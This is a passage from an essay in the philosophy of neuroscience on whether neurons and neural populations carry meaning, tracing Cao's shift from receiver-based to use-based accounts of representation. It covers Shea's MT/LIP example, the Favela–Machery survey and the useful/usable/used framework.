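These figures depend heavily on the choice of stimulus. An auditory neuron would score close to zero if the experimenter flashed lights at the frog, but that wouldn't show that the neuron works poorly. To measure how well it performs, researchers have to use the kind of stimulus it evolved to handle. They usually can't consult its evolutionary history, so they assume that the right stimulus is whichever one the neuron carries the most information about.

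Rathkopf also argues that the amount of information depends on the receiver. Terrorists reportedly hid messages in picture files, and such a file might contain two megabits for the modem that downloads it but only one bit for an attacker who needs to know whether to attack or wait. Similarly, a neuron's bit rate matters only if later stages of the brain can use the variation in its firing. Rathkopf concludes that describing a neuron as transmitting information implies that it is part of a system that processes meaning and works better the more of this variation it can use.

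This seems right about why anyone measures bit rates, but less clearly right about the rates themselves. The figure of 133 bits per second describes a correlation between firing and a set of sounds, and it would be the same if nothing in the frog used that correlation. Function becomes relevant when we treat the figure as a measure of performance. Even then, we don't need to know the function in advance, since researchers assume there is one and use the correlation to find it. Other assumptions would give other answers. Rathkopf mentions one proposal, that evolution instead maximises information per unit of energy.

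Rathkopf doesn't attribute any content to the neuron itself. A neuron can have the function of helping a frog hear without being a receiver for which anything has meaning. So Rathkopf's argument counts against the idea that Shannon information in the brain is independent of function, but not against Cao's conclusion about neurons.

### Content in populations of neurons

Shea (2014), in *Neural Signalling of Probabilistic Vectors*, offers a stronger challenge by finding content at a level between the cell and the organism. Shea's example is an experiment in which macaques watch a cloud of dots, some moving in the same direction and the rest at random. A monkey earns a reward by moving its eyes in the common direction, and the monkeys do this about as well as the noisy evidence allows.

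Shea draws on a model by Beck and colleagues of how the brain chooses the direction of an eye movement. Neurons in a visual area called MT each respond most to a preferred direction of motion, but their firing is noisy. Together, their firing rates represent how probable each direction is at that moment. A later area, LIP, adds up the evidence over time, and a final stage selects the most probable direction for the eye movement.

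An invented case with two neurons and two possible directions, equally likely at the start, shows why adding is enough. In each short interval, one neuron fires 6 pulses on average if the dots are moving right and 3 if they are moving left. The other does the reverse. If the pulses occur at random around these averages, following what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, then

odds of rightward motion = 2^(R − L)

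where R and L are the numbers of pulses from the two neurons. If the counts are 5 and 4, the odds are 2 to 1. If the next interval gives 6 and 4, that interval's odds are 4 to 1. Combining the evidence means multiplying the odds, which gives 8 to 1, but a later neuron only has to add the pulses: 11 − 8 = 3, and 2³ = 8. The first neuron's 5 pulses would have given odds of only about 1.6 to 1 without the second neuron, so the pattern across both is what carries the probability.

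Activity in LIP also correlates with activity in MT, with the light on the monkey's retina and, less reliably, with the number of dots moving together. Shea argues that the probabilities are LIP's content because the monkey's success depends on them. The monkeys learned the task through rewards such as juice, which shaped a mechanism that relies on the link between firing and direction. This explanation also rules out some other candidates for content. For example, activity in MT correlates weakly with the eye movement that will earn the reward, but if that were its content, MT would usually be wrong, and its errors couldn't explain the monkey's success.

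Exactly what LIP represents is still open to dispute. Every direction earned the same reward in this experiment, so LIP might represent expected reward rather than probability. Shea notes that most researchers in the preceding decade had thought it represented reward, and that newer evidence suggested it might track how important a stimulus is, whether good or bad.

This shows that useful content can be found below the level of the whole animal. But Shea rejects the common suggestion that each stage of processing is the consumer of the stage before it. On his account, MT's activity gets its content from the function of the whole system, not from being received by LIP. In this experiment that function is to get the monkey its juice, so Cao's point that the benefit belongs to the organism still holds.

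Shea's account also avoids an awkward feature of Cao's. If the whole monkey is the receiver and LIP is the sender, the sender is part of the receiver, which is unlike anything in Lewis's model. Shea can say that populations of neurons represent the world without identifying a separate receiver for each population. But he then needs another way to decide which parts have content, and he relies on the explanation of the animal's success and on how directly we can read the content from the firing rates. He acknowledges that if rival explanations were always equally good, content would be indeterminate, but he knows of no good argument that they are.

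### Codes that neurons might learn

Neuroscientists often call the relation between a stimulus and a neuron's firing a neural code. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that this metaphor cannot support a theory of brain function. Brette returns to the problem of the receiver in *Neural coding* (2019), a reply to commentators. An experimenter who knows which stimulus was present can learn what a neuron's firing correlates with, but the animal has no independent access to the stimulus and so cannot compare the two.

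Many sensory neurons adapt, firing less when a stimulus stays constant, and researchers sometimes say that this increases the information the neurons transmit. As Brette points out, adaptation changes the code, so it increases information only for someone who knows how the code has changed. The experimenter knows this, but it takes further evidence to show that the rest of the brain also adjusts for the change.

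Cao and Rathkopf (2019), in *Modest and immodest neural codes*, reply that Brette's arguments work against "immodest" codes, which neuroscientists attribute to the signals they study, but do not rule out "modest" codes, which neurons themselves may learn. An immodest code might equate a neuron's firing rate with the angle of an edge in front of the animal. For a modest code, we might imagine a neuron whose synapses strengthen when their input arrives just before it fires. Using only what is available at its own synapses, it could come to respond differently to two inputs because one regularly precedes activity in its neighbours and the other does not.

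Such a code would fit the weak kind of meaning that Cao allowed neurons in 2012. But Cao and Rathkopf warn that modest codes will probably improve explanations only modestly. The imagined neuron's code would be about the timing of pulses in nearby cells. A complete account of it would help explain why the neuron fires when it does, but to explain how the animal sees an edge, we would still need to know how those cells connect to the eye and what the animal does with the result.

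## From receivers to use: the later view of representation

In 2012 Cao asked who receives a neural signal. In *Putting Representations to Use*, published in the journal Synthese in 2022, Cao asked instead what a system does with its internal states. Frances Egan, a philosopher at Rutgers University, described one point from that paper in a discussion with Cao and three other researchers, which Middlebrooks (2025) convened in *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* When a frog catches a fly, light from the fly reaches the frog's eye, activity spreads through its brain and its tongue shoots out. On Egan's reading of Cao, saying that a state in the frog's brain represents the fly picks out the part of this long causal process that matters for explaining how the frog catches its prey.

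*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), which Cao co-wrote, cites the 2022 paper to support the related point that scientists who attribute representations to a brain usually take them to be useful to the brain itself, and not only to the scientists.

This matters for decoding, in which researchers train a program to work out from neural activity what an animal was looking at, or from an artificial neural network's activity what its input was. A successful decoder shows that the researchers can extract the information, but the brain or the network may never do so. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) lists Cao's 2022 paper among accounts of representation inspired by such methods, in its case deep learning.

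Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, a talk in Dublin, separated four things that people mean by "representation".

| What a representation is | Who uses the word this way | Role in explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A thought or experience open to introspection | Everyone, in everyday talk | Something for neuroscience to explain |
| A pattern of neural activity that varies with something of interest | Neuroscientists | A name for a complex physical event |
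| Anything with a certain functional role, such as carrying information for a user | Philosophers and psychologists | A possible bridge between brain and behaviour |
| A scheme that matches a class of contents to a class of physical states | Computational researchers | An abstract mapping, useful because it is systematic |

Cao asked the audience to work out which meanings were used in a textbook passage about vision. According to the passage, the eye's roughly hundred million photoreceptors supply a "bulky and awkward representation" of a scene, from which it would be hard to identify a friend's face, and later stages of vision construct better ones.

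The functional meaning is closest to the 2012 account because it includes a user. But usefulness alone does not make something a representation in this sense. Cao states on one of her slides that not all useful biological processes involve representations, and the beating of the heart is an example.

### Does the word need one meaning?

The philosophers Favela and Machery surveyed researchers on how they use the word "representation". They advertised online and sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked. Of the 736 people who completed the survey, the analysis covered the neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. Participants read about four imaginary experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures of things such as faces and houses. They then rated six descriptions of the response on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three of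 the descriptions imply that the brain activity stands for something: that it represents the picture, is about it or identifies it. The other three were that it responds to the picture, processes it or carries information about it.

A large majority of respondents said that cognition involves representations. Yet in the first experiment, neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the brain activity represented the picture, though they readily said that it responded to the picture and carried information about it. Their answers hardly changed when the activity came from a single neuron instead of a whole brain area, although the distinction between the two mattered a great deal to Cao in 2012.

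Another experiment bears more directly on use. Some participants learned only that activity in a brain area correlated perfectly with a stimulus, while others also learned that the area belonged to a larger network, which gave it a function. The added information made no detectable difference to whether participants thought the area represented the stimulus. In the last experiment, neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to call it a misrepresentation when an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house.

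Favela and Machery concluded that the concept is unclear and confused. In the 2025 discussion, they explained that it is unclear because researchers who call something a representation commit themselves to very little about it. It is confused because researchers use the same word for natural signs, such as smoke, which cannot be false, and for things like maps, which can. Favela and Machery considered reforming or eliminating the concept, and in a later article they suggested that its looseness might help scientists in different fields talk to each other. In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa also defend the concept and treat its ambiguity as a sign of science in progress.

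Cao replied in Mind & Language in 2025 with *Assessing the Landscape of Representational Concepts*. Favela says that the reply lists different uses of the word "representation". According to Middlebrooks's summary, researchers can use the word confidently in various ways that the survey did not capture. In the discussion, Cao said that such variety was not wrong in principle, but that sliding between meanings does harm, as when philosophers read that neuroscience has discovered neural representations and conclude that it has vindicated representations of the kind we can introspect.

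The survey does not rule out Cao's interpretation. Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the survey, points out that the participants had short descriptions of brain activity to go on. Someone who uses "represents" in two senses, and cannot tell which one is meant, might choose the middle of the scale. Favela and Machery found little difference between disciplines, but they had too few participants to compare subfields, which is where Cao expects the differences to be, for example between neuroscientists trained in computer science and those who study neural systems.

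The survey is stronger evidence that neuroscientists do not normally require that something be used before they call it a representation. If so, Cao's emphasis on use does not describe how they all talk, and it has to be justified by improving explanations.

Favela also responded to Cao's list of meanings by asking why, if "representation" can mean this or that, we don't just say "this" or "that". In the discussion, Cao suggested that the meanings share a common requirement that representations be used and usable.

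### Stored memories

A state can be usable even when nothing is using it. John Krakauer, a neurologist and neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Cao that a closed computer contains no Word document, only information that the computer can turn into a document when someone opens it. In the same way, he argued, the phone numbers of Cao's past homes were not representations while Cao was not thinking of them.

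Cao disagreed on both counts. The document is in the computer, and Cao still has the phone numbers, although they are "not current". Cao's reason is that the stored state has a standard format and the system has an established way of turning it into a current representation when needed, which makes it very different from unstructured information that the system could never use. Machery added that a map of Paris buried in his garden would still be a map of Paris.

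Krakauer accepted the difference but thought Cao was only choosing to use the word "representation" more broadly. For him, representation happens in "a conscious, overt moment of use". He wants to protect the word because he sees patients who have lost particular abilities to represent things, and he doubts that talk of neural representations explains those abilities. In *Where did real representations go*, he called Favela and Machery's tolerance of imprecision "a sad fate" for such an important concept.

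His definition seems too narrow even for his own purposes, since he later said in the discussion that he had no problem with unconscious representations. It would also make learning hard to explain. Paul Revere knows the lantern code at noon, when there is nothing to see in the tower. What he has stored, even before he uses it, explains why he can read the lanterns at night and a stranger cannot. Cao made a similar point about Alzheimer's disease, saying that we worry not only about what happens during recall but also that memories will no longer be there to retrieve.

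### Useful, usable and used

*Use and usability* turns this distinction into a general framework. Its seven authors include philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, and it grew out of a collaboration that began at a conference in 2021. Baker and colleagues state their joint position cautiously, saying that there may be no single concept of representation that would satisfy even all of them.

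They ask whether an internal state carries information about something, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format the system could use, and whether the system actually uses it. When a rat is looking for food in a maze, information about the texture of the walls may be easy to read from its neural activity but useless unless the rat decides to climb out. Activity in the retina, by contrast, contains useful information about which objects are in view, but the brain has to process that activity further before it can easily tell one object from another.

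How can information be present but not usable? Imagine two neurons, each either active or silent, with all four combinations equally common. A ball is in view exactly when one neuron is active and the other is silent. Together they carry 1 bit of information about the ball, which is all there is to know. Neuroscientists often test usability with a linear decoder, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a fixed weight, adds the results and answers "ball" if the total passes a threshold. No choice of weights gets more than three of these four combinations right. Now add a third neuron that is active only when both of the others are. It contributes no new information, because its activity depends entirely on theirs, but a linear decoder can now find the ball every time by calculating

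r₁ + r₂ − 2r₃

where each r is 1 if that neuron is active and 0 if it is silent. The total is 1 when there is a ball and 0 when there is not. Baker and colleagues explain the later stages of vision in a similar way. Processing cannot add information about the world to what the eye supplies, but it can make that information easier to use.

Linear decoding is only a rough test of usability, since single neurons can do more than add up their inputs. Usability also depends on the decoder. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone who has the key.

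They then sort researchers' concepts of representation into three levels by how much each requires. They use the brain's fusiform face area to show how the evidence differs.

| Level | What counts as a representation | Evidence from the face area |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | Any state that carries information about something | Its activity depends on whether a face is present |
| 2. Usable | A state with useful information, a usable format or both | A linear decoder can tell faces from other things |
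| 3. Used | A state that affects later processing or behaviour | Stimulating it makes people see face-like things, and damage to it impairs face recognition |

Baker and colleagues think each level suits different research, and they don't regard the higher levels as better. For example, an engineer who wants to reuse part of a trained network for a new task needs to know only whether that part contains the right information in a usable format.

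Their neural example of use is a dot experiment of the kind Shea discusses. Many parts of the brain may carry information about the dots, but intervening in MT changes the monkey's decisions. MT therefore represents direction at Level 3, while an area that carried the same information without affecting the decision would represent direction only at the lower levels.

A machine-learning example shows that being able to decode information from a network does not establish that the network uses it. Researchers trained an artificial network only to sort images of objects into categories. With a linear decoder, they could read an object's pose (the way it was facing) from the network's middle layers, but not from its first or last layers. Pose information is usable in those middle layers, but it is not obviously useful, since a chair belongs to the same category whichever way it faces. Researchers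 could test whether the network uses this information by changing it inside the network and checking whether the network's answers change. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends this kind of test, and notes that in human vision an object's category can be decoded from many areas, only some of which predict how people categorise it. Even in those areas, the activity might predict people's answers without causing them.

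An account based on use also explains error more clearly. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the visual field will at first reach to the wrong side of a cup. The visual system still carries as much information about the cup as before, so nothing has gone wrong at Level 1. At Level 2 we can say that the face area misrepresents an electrical socket as a face, if we assume that its task is to detect faces. At Level 3 we can look for the state that caused a particular mistake, such as reaching to the wrong side of the cup.

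Level 3 also has a limitation. Someone might memorise a sentence in a foreign language by its sound and learn what it means years later. Until then, the sentence's meaning cannot guide the person's behaviour, so a test of actual use would not capture the memory's value for learning. Baker and colleagues recommend the Level 2 concept for such cases. By Cao's retrieval test, the memory would seem to represent the sounds from the start, since the person can recite them at any time, but not yet the sentence's meaning.

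At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level matched how they thought about representation and which matched what they published. Some visitors chose a lower level for their publications than for their thinking, and none chose a higher one. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that researchers who seem unsure about the word "representation" can identify their own level once someone explains the options.

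### Who is the user?

In Cao's 2012 account, a receiver had to gain something from responding to signals. Baker and colleagues require much less of a user. For them, a user is whatever the representation feeds into that performs the task in question, and it need not understand anything. A mouse can be the user of the spatial map in its own brain. A brain area can be the user of activity from the area before it, if it performs part of a larger task such as recognising objects. A user can even be outside the animal that has the representation. A bird that leads a predator away from its young by pretending to be injured uses the predator's representation of the bird as easy prey.

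They use the word "user" throughout, and mention "consumer" only as a term philosophers have sometimes used to frame the problem. Cao's Dublin slides also have "user". "Consumer-based" is therefore a fair description of the 2012 theory, but Cao does not present the later view under that label.

The change from receivers to users affects which systems qualify. In the dot experiment, LIP could be a user of MT's activity because it adds up the evidence, even though only the monkey gets the juice. The furnace that failed the 2012 test could be a user of the thermostat's signal because it heats the house. Flexibility is no longer required, although Cao had not abandoned the idea. The Dublin slides include Kim Sterelny's notion of a decoupled representation, a state that tracks something in the world without having the function of controlling any particular behaviour.

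The joint paper is weak evidence that Cao has retreated from her earlier position. It aims to explain what different researchers mean by "representation", and it states that even a system with representations at all three levels might lack a mind or any genuine understanding. The 2012 paper addressed when a signal has meaning, a stricter question than when a scientist may call something a representation. Cao could still hold that a furnace, or a neuron, does not meet the stricter standard.

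Cao's comments in 2025 also point to continuity. Cao said that a state is used or usable because it belongs to a larger system that does interesting things, and that it makes sense to talk about representation only in that context. Like Shea's account of MT, this view keeps representation dependent on the whole organism without requiring the organism to receive messages from its own parts. But it is hard to reconcile with Level 1, where a state can represent something without being useful, usable or used. Cao seems willing to let others use the word "representation" that way while personally expecting more of the term.

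### Does content depend on the theorist?

Egan shares Cao's interest in what representations contribute to explanation but goes further. She holds that content is always "pragmatically attributed", even for ordinary beliefs, meaning that theorists assign it for their own purposes. In a passage quoted in *Predictive processing and the representation wars*, Egan places content in "the explanatory gloss that accompanies the theory" rather than in the theory itself. A theory of the frog describes the causes that lead from light at the eye to a movement of the tongue. The gloss adds that a certain state represents a fly, which connects those causes with the ability we wanted to explain and lets us count some tongue movements as mistakes. We don't need a similar gloss for digestion because we don't expect the stomach to be rational.

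Machery objected that this gives neuroscientists too much credit for having a definite purpose. He also pointed out that the survey's participants accepted causal descriptions of brain activity but hesitated over "represents", so they cannot have treated the word as just another way of describing causes. This is evidence against the idea that neuroscientists mean only causation by "represents", but it doesn't settle Egan's claim about where content comes from.

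Experiments on use can limit what a theorist may reasonably say about what an animal represents. Baker and colleagues discuss studies in which frogs hunted cardboard cutouts that looked and moved roughly like worms just as they hunted real ones. This suggests that, whatever the researcher is trying to explain, the frogs rely only on features that the cutouts and the worms share. But the result does not settle whether the frog represents food or small moving objects, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even much better evidence about causes would need to be combined with assumptions about the system's goals.

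The early and late views differ most over those goals. In 2012 the receiver had its own rewards, which did not depend on what anyone wanted to explain. The joint paper identifies the user by first choosing a task, and accepts that different descriptions of an animal's tasks will lead to different representations. A theorist who describes the frog's task as feeding has a reason to say that it represents food, and one who describes it as detecting movement has a reason to say that it represents small moving things. Egan would accept that result. To say that one of the theorists is wrong, Cao would need to bring back something like the 2012 requirement and show that what the frog gains favours one description over the other.
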